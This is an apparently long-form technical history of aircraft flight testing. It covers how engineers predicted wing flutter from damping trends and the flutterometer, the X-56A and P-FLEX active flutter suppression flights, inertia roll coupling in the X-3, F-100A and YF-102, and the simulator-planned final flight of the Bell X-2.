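During the flights, the team had to combine data from different Mach numbers, which is common in practice but not strictly consistent with the theory. On the first flight, which reached 274 knots, the flutterometer predicted flutter at 405 knots, and the damping data gave no usable figure. On the second, the damping estimates scattered widely until the aircraft passed 350 knots. By the end of the third flight, at 438 knots, damping extrapolation predicted flutter at about 460 knots. At the last test point, damping extrapolation gave 470 knots, which was 10 knots too high, and the flutterometer still gave 405.

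The early estimates were poor mainly because damping showed no trend towards instability until about 350 knots, which is 76 per cent of the flutter speed and 58 per cent of the dynamic pressure at flutter. A crew watching only damping would have seen no sign of flutter over more than half the range of dynamic pressure. The bending and twisting frequencies gave little warning either, because they didn't come close together until the wing was almost at its flutter speed. This may help explain why the Zimmerman–Weissenburger margin produced no estimate below Mach 0.75.

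Poor data made this worse. The bending mode often responded too weakly to the patches, so only 15 of the 21 test points gave a damping value. Fitting the curve takes three points, but at the lower Mach numbers at most two of the three had good data. A stronger exciter might have solved that problem, but the damping would still have fallen just as late.

Even near the end of the tests, the flutter speed predicted from damping depended on a judgement about how to extend the trend. Lind and colleagues found that different choices changed the prediction by up to 30 knots, although the last test point was only 15 knots below flutter.

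### A worked example

The numbers in this example are invented. Suppose a crew measures damping ratios of 0.040, 0.041 and 0.040 at 250, 300 and 350 knots. The quadratic through these points is

ζ = 0.041 − 0.0000004 × (V − 300)²

and it reaches zero near 620 knots. The crew appears to have 270 knots in hand.

At 400 knots, the damping ratio is 0.033. A new quadratic through the readings at 300, 350 and 400 knots reaches zero at about 502 knots. The crew has flown 50 knots faster, and the estimated margin before flutter has shrunk by 168 knots, to 102. Fitting all four points, including the reading at 250 knots, gives 526 knots instead, and there is no obvious reason in the data to prefer either estimate.

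The first estimate was also very sensitive to small errors. If the reading at 350 knots had been 0.039, the curve would have reached zero at 553 knots. If it had been 0.041, the curve would have reached zero at 778 knots. With a reading of 0.042, the three points would lie on a rising straight line that reaches zero only at a negative speed. Errors of this size are easy to make when the structure is barely responding.

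### Lind's advice on combining the methods

Lind advises crews to start with the flutterometer, which gives a conservative estimate from the first test point, and to rely more on the flight-data methods as they approach the speed it predicts. By then the damping should be changing enough for extrapolation to work. He says they must still expand the envelope with "extreme caution".

The test wing suited this plan because its damping began to fall at about 350 knots, which gave the crew 55 knots to establish a trend before reaching the flutterometer's limit of 405 knots. On other wings, damping may not fall so early. If it had stayed flat up to 405 knots on this one, the crew would have had to stop at a limit that might be too cautious or fly past it with no trend to follow. This crew could risk flying past it because only a small foam wing was in danger.

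The cautious figure would also restrict an aircraft that has to be certified. Under the 15 per cent margin for airliners, a flutter speed of 405 knots would allow a dive speed of 352 knots, whereas the true flutter speed would allow 400. At 352 knots the damping had barely started to fall, so engineers would have learned very little from the flight test about the flutter beyond that speed.

The flutterometer's prediction did not improve during the flights because the team had set it never to reduce its allowance for error, since an error in the model might be visible at only some test points. Afterwards, Lind and colleagues filtered the data and let the program correct the model. The revised version predicted the flutter speed to within 10 knots from any test point. That is encouraging, but they developed it on the same data, after the wing had broken and they knew the true speed.

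Tests on one wing can't establish which method is best. In simulations reported in *Flutter Prediction from Flight Flutter Test Data*, Dimitriadis and Cooper (2001) found that a method that identifies the terms in the equations of motion worked best on simple structures, while the damping fit and the envelope function were the most reliable on larger ones. Both were among the methods that did badly on the test wing at low speed.

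### Flying past flutter in the X-56A

Designers normally keep flutter outside the envelope by making wings stiff, which adds weight. The alternative is to let a flexible wing reach its flutter speed and have a computer move the control surfaces to damp the vibration. The US Air Force and NASA tested this with the X-56A, an uncrewed, tailless jet with a 28-foot wingspan and interchangeable wings. It first flew on 26 July 2013 (Jordan, 2014, *X-56A Demonstrator Achieves Successful First Flight*).

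Lockheed Martin built two X-56A aircraft. It flew the first successfully with stiff wings, then lost it on the first takeoff with flexible ones. NASA flew the second with flexible wings and took it past its flutter speed in 2018 and 2019. *Flying Beyond Flutter with the X-56A Aircraft* (Schaefer, Suh and colleagues, 2023) describes how the team did this over 31 flights.

Flutter on this aircraft involves the whole body. When the nose pitches up, the wings bend up. As speed rises, the pitching frequency increases until it is close to the wing-bending frequency, and the two motions then reinforce each other. Engineers had predicted this with models, and the flights confirmed it.

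The team raised the speed in 10-knot steps, then in 5-knot steps within 10 knots of the predicted flutter speed. At each new speed, the computer first briefly deflected the outboard control surfaces, and engineers continued only if the damping ratio with the control system working was above 0.04. A pilot on the ground then tested the handling, and further tests measured the control system's gain and phase margins, which had to be at least 3 decibels and 30 degrees. The team retuned the system if it expected either margin to fall short at the next step.

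These checks showed that the aircraft was safe to fly with active control, but they could not show the speed at which it would flutter without it, because a good control system damps the vibration both below and above that speed. The engineers therefore moved all the control surfaces in small, carefully mixed oscillations and used the response to work out how the aircraft would behave without active control. They then calculated the Zimmerman–Weissenburger margin from the resulting frequencies and damping.

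Predictions from the flutter margin were poor at low speeds but came within 1 knot of the flutter speed when made from 10 knots below it. Flutter began at 111 knots with little fuel and 114 knots with a nearly full tank. Damping started to fall only at around 100 knots, roughly 90 per cent of the flutter speed, so a crew using 10-knot steps and watching damping alone would have had about one step's warning. The two frequencies had started converging earlier, which suits this method.

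To confirm the result, the team froze the control surfaces in flight, first for one cycle of the vibration and later for up to three or four. After each freeze, the computer took over again and damped the motion. Below the flutter speed the vibration died away during the freeze, and at the flutter speed it stayed roughly the same size. About 2 knots above the flutter speed, the vibration was approaching the test limits by the third swing, and the team stopped increasing speed for these tests. With the system on, the aircraft flew to 120 knots.

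### A drone that broke without its crew noticing

A European team did something similar in 2023 with P-FLEX, a 70-kilogram drone with a seven-metre wingspan. The team had planned to use Lind's flutterometer but dropped it because it was hard to run on board in real time, according to Bartasevicius, Teubl and colleagues (2024), in *Lessons Learned from Flight Testing Active Flutter Suppression Technologies*.

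The drone's computer estimated damping continuously from the drone's response to natural turbulence. Soal, Schwochow and colleagues (2024), in *Flutter Flight Testing*, report that the damping of the wing's twisting mode fell from 3.3 per cent at 44 metres per second to 0.4 per cent at 54. Extending this trend predicted flutter at 56 to 58 metres per second. An updated model predicted it at 52, a speed the drone had already passed without fluttering. The team then used active control to fly the drone faster than all these speeds.

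For the last flight, the team turned the control off to find the flutter speed directly. In rough air, the drone surprised the crew by passing 56 metres per second and reaching 59 with no apparent trouble. Video later showed that it had already broken. A gust had set off a large vibration at about 56 metres per second, which died away and then returned, damaging the mount of a weighted rod on the left wing. The rods were there to make the wing flutter at a convenient speed. The loose rod acted as a damper, so the crew was unknowingly testing an altered aircraft that could fly faster than the intact one.

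### Results from 2025 and 2026

Chao, Wu and Yang (2026) write in *A Co-Kriging-Based Flutter Boundary Prediction Method* that extending the damping trend is still the most common method. They say engineers make limited use of model-based methods because the models differ from real flight. Their proposed method estimates the general trend from many quick model calculations and corrects it with a few flight measurements. They report that preliminary results were more accurate than those from either source alone, but give no figures.

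The choice of model can greatly change the predicted flutter speed. In a simulation, *Data-Driven Flutter Suppression via HODMD, DMDc and Constrained MPC* (2026) found a flutter speed of 45.4 metres per second when the calculation included the delay with which air forces follow the wing's motion. A simpler calculation without the delay gave 30.1 metres per second, 34 per cent lower. In *Damping Identification Sensitivity in Flutter Speed Estimation*, Dessena, Pontillo and colleagues (2025) compared ways of extracting frequency and damping from a ground test of a flexible model wing. Two newer techniques led to flutter speeds within 3 and 5 per cent of those from an established one. The speeds from the established technique were also calculated, so the comparison is evidence that the techniques agree, but it doesn't show that any of them predicts the wing's actual flutter speed.

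Méndez (2026), in *Physics-constrained identification of near-flutter aeroelastic damping from finite records*, studied how long a crew must record a vibration to tell whether it is growing. Very close to flutter, the vibration's size hardly changes. In one simulated record, it grew by only about 1.3 per cent over 60 cycles. Its frequency is much easier to measure, because a small error in timing builds up with every cycle.

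Méndez used frequency to improve the damping estimate. On the simulated wing section, frequency changed about 3.75 times as fast as the growth rate when speed changed, so a measured shift in frequency also indicated a shift in damping. At a speed 0.2 per cent away from flutter, with fairly clean data, this method cut the record needed for a 95 per cent chance of the right answer from 15 cycles to 5. At this wing's 13 cycles a second, the record shortens from about 1.2 seconds to 0.4, which is useful for a jet that dives through its test altitude in 4 seconds.

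The records were synthetic and contained a single mode, while a real wing has several. The engineers must also know the relation between frequency and damping before the test, and they would normally get it from a simulation. Méndez found that a simulation whose time steps were too coarse got the frequency right to within 0.34 per cent but showed a growing vibration as a decaying one. If the assumed relation is wrong enough, the method can make the same mistake in flight.

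## Inertia roll coupling in the X-3 and F-100A, 1954

In late 1954 two new American jets, the Douglas X-3 and the North American F-100A, went out of control during fast rolls. In one of the worst cases, the nose swung far to one side and then pitched violently until the roll stopped. Engineers call this inertia roll coupling, a divergence in pitch or yaw caused by rolling fast in an aircraft whose mass lies mostly along its fuselage. Flutter crews increase speed in steps because they know the danger lies at higher speeds, but this case of roll coupling happened at only Mach 0.7. An engineer at NASA's predecessor, the National Advisory Committee for Aeronautics (NACA), had published the theory of roll coupling in 1948.

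### Why a fast roll can swing the nose

Imagine a dumb-bell, two equal weights on a light rod, flying lengthwise and spinning about its line of flight. If the rod points exactly along that line, the spin does not tilt it. If the rod tilts slightly, each weight circles the line of flight, and centrifugal force pulls it outward and increases the tilt. On an aircraft, the tail resists the tilt, like the tail of a weathervane.

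If each weight has mass m and sits a distance l from the middle, tilting the rod by a small angle ψ moves each weight lψ away from the line of flight. At a roll rate of p radians per second (a radian is about 57 degrees), the centrifugal force on each weight is mp²lψ. This force acts on an arm of length l, so the two weights together produce a turning moment of 2ml²p²ψ, or Ip²ψ, where I is the rod's moment of inertia. If the aircraft swings from side to side at ω radians per second when it isn't rolling, the tail's restoring moment is Iω²ψ. The centrifugal moment is therefore larger than the restoring moment when p exceeds ω.

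A real aircraft has one natural frequency in pitch and another in yaw. It becomes unstable when its roll rate reaches about the lower of the two. In theory, it becomes stable again once the roll rate exceeds both, much as a spinning shaft runs smoothly again above its critical speeds. If the two frequencies are equal, the unstable range between them disappears.

Weight in the wings helps in yaw, because centrifugal force pulls the wingtips outward and holds the wings square to the roll axis. Day (1997), in *Coupling Dynamics in Aircraft*, gives equations that allow for this. If damping is ignored, they put the two critical roll rates at

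p = ω_yaw / √((Iy − Ix)/Iz) and p = ω_pitch / √((Iz − Ix)/Iy)

where Ix, Iy and Iz are the moments of inertia in roll, pitch and yaw. The aircraft diverges at any roll rate between them.

Day uses (Ix − Iy)/Iz as the main inertia ratio. It is −1 if all the mass lies along the fuselage and zero if the roll and pitch inertias are equal. The tendency to couple grows stronger as the ratio approaches −1.

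| Aircraft | Yaw inertia divided by roll inertia | Inertia ratio |
|---|---|---|
| X-15 | 24.0 | −0.94 |
| X-3 | 15.9 | −0.88 |
| Space Shuttle | 8.0 | −0.84 |
| YF-102 | 8.7 | −0.81 |
| F-100A | 5.9 | −0.71 |
| X-2 | 5.8 | −0.70 |

The danger depends on each aircraft's natural frequencies as well as the ratio. The F-100A is near the bottom of the table, but Day gives it a critical roll rate of 1.6 radians per second in the conditions of its best-documented incident, compared with 2.5 for the X-3 in the conditions of its own. At 1.6 radians per second, a complete roll takes about four seconds, which is not especially fast for a fighter.

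*A Flight Investigation of the Effect of Steady Rolling* (Bergrun and Nickel, 1953) describes a drop test of a wingless body with tail fins and a system that controlled its roll rate as it fell. The body's moments of inertia were 5 slug-feet² in roll and 800 in both pitch and yaw, so (Iy − Ix)/Iz was 795/800, or 0.994. Its lower natural frequency was about 0.5 cycles per second, or 3.14 radians per second, which gives a predicted critical roll rate of 3.14/√0.994, or 3.15 radians per second. As the control system increased the roll rate from zero towards 4 radians per second, the body began to diverge at about 3.5, which is 11 per cent above the prediction. This is reasonable agreement, because the roll rate was still rising and a divergence takes time to show.

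### Phillips's note of 1948

William Phillips discovered inertia roll coupling by accident. In 1947 his colleagues at NACA's Langley laboratory in Virginia were preparing to drop a 1,350-pound model of the XS-1 rocket aircraft from high altitude to test whether its elevator would work near the speed of sound. Phillips (1998), in *Journey in Aeronautical Research*, recalls looking along the model from behind, as he did with his own model aeroplanes, and seeing that the wing was twisted. He calculated that the twist would roll the model at about 250 degrees a second, so the team added small wedges to counter it.

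The model still rolled as it fell. At around Mach 0.75, too slow for shock waves to be the likely cause, it pitched wildly between nose-up and nose-down stalls. It then stopped rolling, pulled out of its dive and crashed in a swamp about a mile from the range. Phillips suspected a gyroscopic effect and worked out the equations.

Phillips (1948), in *Effect of Steady Rolling on Longitudinal and Directional Stability*, warned that fast rolls, especially full 360-degree rolls, could bring some aircraft to dangerous attitudes. He described the aircraft at risk as dense and short in span, with most of their weight in the fuselage, and flown at high altitude. Altitude matters because, at the same true speed, an aircraft rolls about as fast high up as it does low down, but its natural frequencies are lower. For one existing research aircraft at Mach 0.8, he calculated that the roll rate would exceed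 the pitch frequency at 28,000 feet with one centre of gravity position and at 46,000 feet with another. He advised designers to provide plenty of stability in both pitch and yaw, in roughly equal amounts if possible.

This described the next generation of fighters well, but the note named none of them, and designers mostly didn't recognise their own aircraft in it. Weil (1961), in *Application of Analytical Techniques to Flight Evaluations in Critical Control Areas*, wrote that people had largely treated such predictions as "an academic curiosity" until the predicted behaviour occurred in flight.

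There were understandable reasons for this. The usual stability theory left out the inertia forces due to rolling, and Phillips thought this omission was probably justified for most conventional aircraft. His university courses had not covered the subject. Few engineers had computers that could solve the full equations. The instability also vanishes when the roll stops, so an aircraft can fly straight and turn gently for months without showing it.

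The excuse was weaker by August 1953, when Bergrun and Nickel published their confirmation. They had made their drop tests at Edwards, where the X-3 and F-100A would encounter inertia roll coupling in 1954, but they discussed the results mainly as a problem for missile designers.

Sources disagree somewhat about how far the engineers at Edwards expected roll coupling. ETHW's *Research Airplanes Without Rockets* says they considered the slender X-3 ideal for studying it, and also attributes Chuck Yeager's tumble in the X-1A in December 1953 to roll coupling. Day, who worked at Edwards at the time, calls the motions of 1954 unexpected, and Weil, who helped investigate them, gives much the same impression. Someone may well have seen the connection beforehand, but there is no sign that it changed how the pilots flew the first rolls.

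### What was known when the F-100A entered service

According to the Air Force Flight Test Center's *May 25, 1953*, the F-100 prototype flew seven months ahead of schedule and passed the speed of sound on its first flight. The first production F-100A flew on 9 October 1953, five days before the second prototype. North American was thus completing service aircraft after less than five months of flying with a single prototype. These dates do not show which rolls the company had flown by then.

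North American had a more specific warning from its own flights. In late 1954, when the F-100A was just entering operational squadrons, a NACA pilot lost control of one in a roll. Weil notes that North American had measured similar large swings months earlier. Henry Spencer adds in a Usenet post that the Air Force pilot Pete Everest had warned about the small fin, and that his superiors dismissed this as a problem for the extremes of the envelope. Spencer's account is second-hand and unsourced, so it is much weaker evidence than Weil's statement about measured data.

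George Welch, North American's chief test pilot, died on 12 October 1954. This Day in Aviation reports that he was diving the ninth production F-100A at Mach 1.55 and planned to pull out at 7.3 g to verify the aircraft's design limits. A bomber crew saw the fighter dive past, apparently under control, and then disintegrate.

If roll coupling caused Welch's accident, the aircraft must have been rolling as well as pulling out, because a straight pull-out should not cause roll coupling. Day lists Welch's death among the accidents in aileron rolls and says that rolling pull-outs in the early F-100A tests produced very violent motions. A pull-out raises the angle of attack, so the fuselage is already tilted away from the line of flight when the roll begins.

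Day also lists the supersonic bailout that badly injured George Smith, another North American pilot, and dates it to 1954. Most accounts date it to February 1955 and blame jammed controls, so it is poor evidence of roll coupling.

### Two rolls in the X-3

Douglas had designed the X-3 for Mach 2, with a long, thin fuselage and tiny wings, but its temporary engines could take it past Mach 1 only in a dive. Joe Walker of NACA began flying it in August 1954 and gathered data on stability, pressures and loads in his first nine flights.

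On the tenth flight, which the Super Sabre Society dates to 27 October, Walker made two abrupt rolls to the left with the rudder centred. The first was at Mach 0.92 and 30,000 feet. The aircraft swung a long way in both pitch and yaw, which Day calls "quite disturbing", but the loads were acceptable, so Walker went on to the next test point. He dived to reach Mach 1.05, levelled off and rolled again.

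The nose began to swing sideways after about one second, when the roll rate reached the critical 2.5 radians per second. At four seconds the sideslip was 20 degrees, and the aircraft pitched down to an angle of attack of −13 degrees. Walker pulled the stick back, and the angle of attack overshot to +19 degrees. The motion died away when he centred the controls.

Saltzman and Ayers (1995), in *Selected Examples of NACA/NASA Supersonic Flight Research*, report that the load went from −6.7 g to +7.0 g within half a second. Their chart marks the design limits as −3 g and 7.33 g, so the downward load was more than twice its limit. The sideways load came close to its 2 g limit, and the shear load on the fin reached about 56 per cent of its design value.

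The first roll had given a clear warning, since Walker could not explain the large swings. At the same altitude, going from Mach 0.92 to Mach 1.05 raises dynamic pressure by 30 per cent, so similar angles would produce larger forces. Under the rule that crews apply to loads and flutter, he would have returned to base and let the engineers explain the first result. But the limit applied to the loads, and they had stayed within it.

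### Finding the cause

NACA's own F-100A incident happened at a much lower speed. During the first series of planned rolls, the pilot applied two-thirds aileron to the left from level flight at Mach 0.70 and 32,000 feet. The sideslip and angle of attack grew steadily for three seconds and then very quickly. The sideslip reached 26 degrees, the angle of attack went off the recorder's scale at −16 degrees, and the load reached −4.4 g, exceeding the design limit by half. The instrument that recorded roll rate, the measurement the engineers most needed, failed during the manoeuvre.

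Some of them recognised roll coupling, while others suspected that the aircraft was unstable in pitch at low angles of attack, or simply unstable in yaw. NACA's station at Edwards sent Weil and his colleague Hubert Drake to Langley to consult Phillips. There the engineers ran the problem on an analog computer, which solves the equations of motion using varying voltages to represent angles and speeds.

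The usual calculations treated pitching separately from rolling and yawing, and they could not reproduce what had happened. Equations that linked all three motions matched the flight record fairly well. The engineers then varied the aircraft's characteristics one at a time and found that the main fault was too little stability in yaw.

North American cut its delivery time for a larger fin from 90 days to nine. Scott Crossfield, a NACA pilot, tested the F-100A with the original fin and with two others, 11.3 and 27.5 per cent larger. This time the programme began with small aileron deflections and limited bank angles. The aircraft never diverged completely with either new fin, though its sideslip reached 20 degrees with the smaller of the two.

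The largest fin roughly doubled the stability in yaw. Part of a fin's effect goes to countering the fuselage's tendency to turn sideways, so a modest increase in area can greatly increase the net stability. But the natural frequency depends on the square root of stability, so doubling the stability raises the critical roll rate by only about 41 per cent, from 1.6 to roughly 2.3 radians per second. Pilots could still reach sideslip angles of 14 or 15 degrees in full-aileron rolls at low dynamic pressure. The larger fin reduced the coupling to a tolerable level, and North American adopted it for production. NASA notes that the company also extended the wingtips.

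The study also showed that several things could make a roll worse. In the simulator, rolls produced almost no pitching or yawing when the aircraft's long axis of inertia began in line with the flight path, but large motions when it began 4 degrees away. Rolls to the left produced swings 30 per cent larger than those in rolls to the right, because the spinning engine acted as a gyroscope. A small movement of the stabiliser could also change the outcome.

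### When small steps in rolling also failed

The test plans for both aircraft included rolls but no calculation of how rolling would disturb pitch and yaw, so crews had no reason to increase the rate or length of rolls in careful steps. They had expanded the speed envelope without learning how fast either aircraft could safely roll at those speeds.

Building up rolls gradually did not prevent the problem when Walker tried it in 1955 with the YF-102, a delta-winged interceptor. He began with small, short rolls and stopped when the sideslip reached about 10 degrees, and the aircraft recovered at once. Moderate rolls through 180 degrees also went well. He then let a roll continue at Mach 0.75 and 39,500 feet. After about four seconds, at a bank angle of 256 degrees, the sideslip began to grow much faster. Walker reversed the ailerons, but the aircraft kept rolling and the sideslip reached 30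 degrees. He pushed the stick forward, because pulling back had made things worse in the F-100A, but that did not help either. The motion stopped only after he centred the controls. The thin air kept the loads moderate.

Weil later called it a mistake that his team had not run computer studies before these flights. When the team did run them, the calculations showed a break in the relation between aileron deflection and roll rate. Near the critical rate, almost identical deflections could produce very different motions. A pilot who increases the deflection in small steps can therefore get a sudden large change in response. A short roll may also end before the divergence has time to grow. Weil concluded that in some cases "even the smallest incremental steps were not adequate flight safeguards".

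NACA used a different order with the F-104A in 1957, starting with computer studies, which indicated problems at low and negative angles of attack. It then made 35 flights to find the safe limits for rolling and encountered no uncontrollable motions. Weil recommended this as the general procedure. Engineers should calculate during design which rolls would be dangerous, measure the aircraft's stability in gentle manoeuvres, correct the calculation and compare it with results from some easy rolls. The pilot should approach the marginal rolls only if the calculated and measured results agree, trying each critical aileron deflection at small bank angles first.

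The calculations had limits too. The first attempt to reproduce the YF-102 roll gave swings of about the right size at the wrong times, and the engineers had to reduce the yaw stability they had assumed slightly to get a good match. They could make that correction because they already had the flight record. For a roll that nobody had flown, they could only vary the uncertain values and see how much the answer changed. Weil still thought that once calculation and flight agreed on the milder rolls, crews should rely on the computer for the worst ones instead of flying them.

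## The last flight of the Bell X-2, 1956

NACA's engineers had run computer studies of the YF-102 only after its dangerous roll, but they ran them for the Bell X-2 rocket aircraft before its last flight. They calculated that the X-2 would go out of control if its pilot turned too tightly above about Mach 2.4, and Captain Milburn Apt of the US Air Force practised the situation on a simulator. On 27 September 1956, Apt reached Mach 3.2, began a turn, lost control and died.

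Bell built two X-2s, largely to study how air friction heats an aircraft near Mach 3. A B-50 bomber dropped the X-2 at about 30,000 feet. The X-2's rocket burned for a little over two minutes, and the pilot then glided to the dry lakebed at Edwards. An explosion destroyed one X-2 in 1953. The Air Force flew the other, while NACA supplied instruments and advice and waited to take it over.

### A simulator corrected after each flight

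Richard Day, NACA's project engineer for the X-2, connected an Air Force analog computer to a control stick and a cathode-ray screen. The computer solved the X-2's equations of motion fast enough for a pilot to fly the simulated aircraft. In *At the High Speed Flight Station*, Boslaugh recalls that engineers entered an aircraft's characteristics by plugging in cables and turning volume controls.

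The first settings came from wind tunnels and theory, and Day's team then replaced them with flight measurements. On each flight, NACA asked the pilot to jab the controls briefly and let the aircraft swing. Engineers calculated the aircraft's stability in yaw from the frequency of the swing.

Before the next flight, engineers extended the measured curves to the planned Mach number, reduced the simulated stability to match, and had the pilot fly the simulator. *Flight Behavior of the X-2 Research Airplane* (Day and Reisert, 1959) reports that they also varied the most important values. The foreword to Day's book says that no test pilot had previously been able to try his aircraft's handling at a condition he had not yet flown.

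### Ailerons that roll the aircraft the wrong way

The danger showed up in a simulator at a planning session before the X-2 had flown under power. When anyone tried to bank at a simulated Mach 3, the wings stayed level or rolled the other way, and violent motions followed. The engineers recognised these motions as inertia roll coupling, but they had not seen the slow reversal that led to it before. Hubert Drake, who was watching, suggested the cause.

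To roll right, a pilot raises the right aileron and lowers the left. On the X-2 at high speed, this also pushed the nose to the left, so the air met the aircraft from the right. The X-2 tended to roll away from the side the air came from, in this case to the left, opposite to the roll the pilot wanted. The fin limited the swing, but it became less effective as Mach number and angle of attack increased. The X-2 flew with its rudder locked at supersonic speeds, so the pilot had only the ailerons to work with.

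Four quantities decide the outcome. Taking each as a positive number, let N_β be the fin's restoring moment per degree of sideslip, N_δ the unwanted yawing moment per degree of aileron, L_δ the rolling moment per degree of aileron, and L_β the opposing rolling moment per degree of sideslip. If the pilot applies aileron δ, the nose swings until the two yawing moments balance, at a sideslip of

β = (N_δ / N_β) × δ

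The rolling moment that remains is L_δ × δ − L_β × β, which equals

L_δ × δ × (1 − 1/K), where K = (N_β × L_δ) / (L_β × N_δ)

Day's team called K the control parameter. At K = 2 the ailerons have half their normal effect, and at K = 1 they have none. Below 1 they roll the aircraft the wrong way, and at K = 0.8 they do so with a quarter of their normal effect.

More aileron doesn't help, because the unwanted sideslip grows in the same proportion. A lower angle of attack does help, because it restores some of the fin's effectiveness. The X-2 pilots therefore practised pushing the nose over until they were almost weightless. Their rule for avoiding the problem was to keep the angle of attack low until the aircraft had slowed to Mach 2.4. Day and Reisert report that between Mach 2.7 and 3.2, the most pessimistic settings gave stable flight at an angle of attack of about 2 degrees and a divergence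 above 4 degrees. Turning requires more lift, and therefore a higher angle of attack.

### How far the data reached

Frank "Pete" Everest, the Air Force's main X-2 pilot, reached Mach 1.40 in April 1956, Mach 2.53 in May and Mach 2.87 on 23 July, according to NASA's *Bell X-2 Starbuster*. Hallion's *On the Frontier* (1984) reports that Day and Drake watched the stability curves anxiously and urged the Air Force to increase speed in steps smaller than half a Mach number.

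No pilot had made the control jabs used to measure stability at speeds above Mach 2.4, so Apt was 0.8 of a Mach number beyond the stability data when he reached Mach 3.2. His increase in speed was modest compared with earlier steps, because Everest had reached Mach 2.87 in July, but that flight had added no stability measurements. Everest had also kept the nose low and slowed to Mach 2.2 before turning, so his flight was good evidence that an X-2 could fly straight at Mach 2.87 but didn't test whether it could turn at that speed.

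Everest may have had a personal reason to take the simulator seriously. Engineers had expected the X-1A, an earlier Bell rocket aircraft, to lose directional stability quickly above Mach 2.3, and in 1953 it began to tumble at Mach 2.44 with Yeager flying. A year later, Everest flew its sister aircraft to Mach 2.3. Hallion writes that the wings rocked by as much as 70 degrees before he slowed down.

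The X-2 predictions were still extrapolations, and Hallion calls them "dubious". Takahashi (2024), in *Ezra Kotcher and the Configuration Aerodynamics of the Bell X-1 and X-2*, explains that when NACA discussed the aircraft's shape in 1946, it could test at Mach 1.8 and above only with a tiny model in a 9-inch tunnel or a model on a rocket. Tunnel tests of the X-2's ailerons at up to Mach 3.71 came only after the crash. The yaw that ailerons cause is also hard to predict. The NASA pilot Milton Thompson (2000), in *Flight Research*, says that on the XB-70 bomber this yaw had the opposite sign from the prediction, and that an error of this kind led to the loss of a B-58. A pilot therefore had reason to doubt exactly where the X-2's boundary lay. Because the error could have gone either way, the safe response was to turn later and more gently.

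### A deadline and an unclear speed limit

In June 1956 the Air Force agreed to hand the X-2 to NACA by 1 October. NACA wanted to make a few flights before winter rain flooded the lakebed, but the Air Force wanted to reach Mach 3 first. Everest left for a staff post after his July flight. His successor, Iven Kincheloe, took the aircraft to 126,200 feet and then made several attempts at Mach 3.05, but engine trouble cut each one short, according to Merlin's *Starbuster* (2011). The Air Force obtained extra time to qualify another pilot, one month according to Hallion and two according to Merlin.

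That pilot was Apt, who had never flown a rocket aircraft or even glided the X-2. But he had flown many roll-coupling tests in the F-100, followed X-2 flights in a chase aircraft, and practised on Day's simulator at several speeds up to Mach 3.

Accounts of Apt's target speed differ. Day writes that the Air Force scheduled the flight to reach Mach 3, while Boslaugh, who worked under Day on the accident investigation, remembers a planned speed of Mach 2.8. Merlin says that Apt at first had a limit of Mach 2.45, which planners later changed. The original limit would have kept him very close to the measured data. Merlin also says that Apt was told to make no effort to reach maximum speed, but the flight plan called for the most efficient path to high speed, so a pilot who followed it well would go very fast whether he was trying to or not.

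According to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *The Last Flight of the X-2* (1957), the planners put Apt's chance of flying a perfect path at one in a thousand, since Everest had come close only once in eight powered flights. In effect, they were relying on Apt's inexperience to keep him slow. General Holtoner, Apt's commander, considered setting a speed limit but decided that a newcomer shouldn't have to concentrate on the machmeter. He told the magazine that he regretted this decision.

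### Sixty seconds after burnout

Apt flew the path almost perfectly, and the engine burned about 15 seconds longer than predicted. Other accounts give smaller figures, partly because they make a different comparison. Day and Reisert, for example, found that it burned 12.5 seconds longer than on Everest's record flight, adding the equivalent of 5.2 seconds at full thrust. The X-2 was in a shallow dive at Mach 3.2 when the engine stopped. Day read the following sequence from the recovered instruments.

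| Seconds after burnout | Event |
|---|---|
| 2 | Apt raises the nose and starts to bank left |
| 12 | The angle of attack has reached 5 degrees, and the ailerons are back at neutral |
| 12 to 19 | Apt applies right aileron, but the aircraft keeps rolling left and sideslip grows to 8 degrees |
| 19 | The roll rate passes 1.35 radians per second, the critical value for inertia roll coupling |
| 20 | The angle of attack jumps to 20 degrees, and an upright spin begins |
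| 28 | The nose pitches down by 70 degrees into an inverted spin |
| 30 | The aircraft drops below the speed of sound |
| about 62 | Apt separates the nose capsule at about 40,000 feet |

The reversal developed over 17 seconds, and roll coupling then threw the aircraft into a spin in one second. The X-2's escape system was its nose capsule, but the capsule's parachute only steadied it. The pilot had to climb out and use his own parachute, and the capsule hit the ground before Apt could do so.

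Day recalls that the traces on the recovered film looked exactly like those from the training runs, but the comparison he published with Reisert in 1959 shows a less exact match. They found from wind-tunnel data that arrived after the crash that K should have fallen below 1 above Mach 3.1 even at a low angle of attack, so trouble could have been expected before burnout. The aircraft diverged about 20 seconds later than that. To reproduce the divergence on the computer, they had to make the fin slightly more effective and the ailerons' unwanted yaw slightly weaker. The simulator had shown the pilots the right kind of failure and roughly when to expect it, though the real aircraft was slightly more stable than the tunnel data implied.

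### Why Apt turned

Day thinks the long burn had trapped Apt. At 2,094 mph, an aircraft covers almost 9 miles in 15 seconds, and the X-2 was now a glider heading away from its only planned landing site. If Apt waited to slow to Mach 2.4 before turning, as his briefing required, he would end up even further away. Everest had not faced this problem because his burn was shorter.

Day also reports that most pilots had expressed some distrust of the simulator, which nobody had used to plan flights before. He does not claim to know whether that distrust or the distance from the runway determined Apt's decision. Apt left no explanation, and Day had built the simulator, so he was not a neutral witness to how pilots received it. Still, the distrust is easy to believe, because a pilot who had seen the reversal only on a screen had to weigh it against the fact that he was getting farther from the runway.

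Hallion offers a different explanation. The X-2's instruments lagged, and the cockpit film shows the machmeter reading Mach 3 for more than ten seconds, so Apt may have thought he was flying more slowly than he was. This can't be the whole answer, because even Mach 3 was far too fast to turn safely. Boslaugh's account also counts against it. He writes that Apt radioed that he was above Mach 3 and turning, and that Day called back "Don't turn yet!" However, Day's book doesn't mention this exchange, and the 1957 magazine article quotes Apt as saying only that the engine had cut out and he was turning. Distance seems the most likely reason, though the evidence for it is circumstantial.

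The Air Force's own historian of the programme blamed decisions made before take-off, and asked why a pilot with so little experience had been "shoved into the cockpit" for a maximum-performance flight. Apt could have made a slower flight first, which would have given him some feel for the glide home that the simulator could not.

### The X-15 and its lower tail

The X-2's loss also deprived the team behind the next rocket aircraft, the X-15, of stability and control data it needed, according to ETHW's *The X-15 Project*. North American built three X-15s, which made 199 flights between 1959 and 1968 and reached Mach 6.7 and 354,200 feet. Day planned much of the early envelope expansion on a more capable simulator, where he found another case in which normal use of the ailerons would cause a loss of control.

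The X-15 had a large fin above the fuselage and another below it. The designers added the lower fin because they feared that the rocket might push slightly off-centre and swing the nose in the thin air near the end of the burn. That problem never occurred. But when Day simulated descents from about 200,000 feet and above, which required a high angle of attack, the aircraft was barely controllable with its automatic dampers working and uncontrollable without them.

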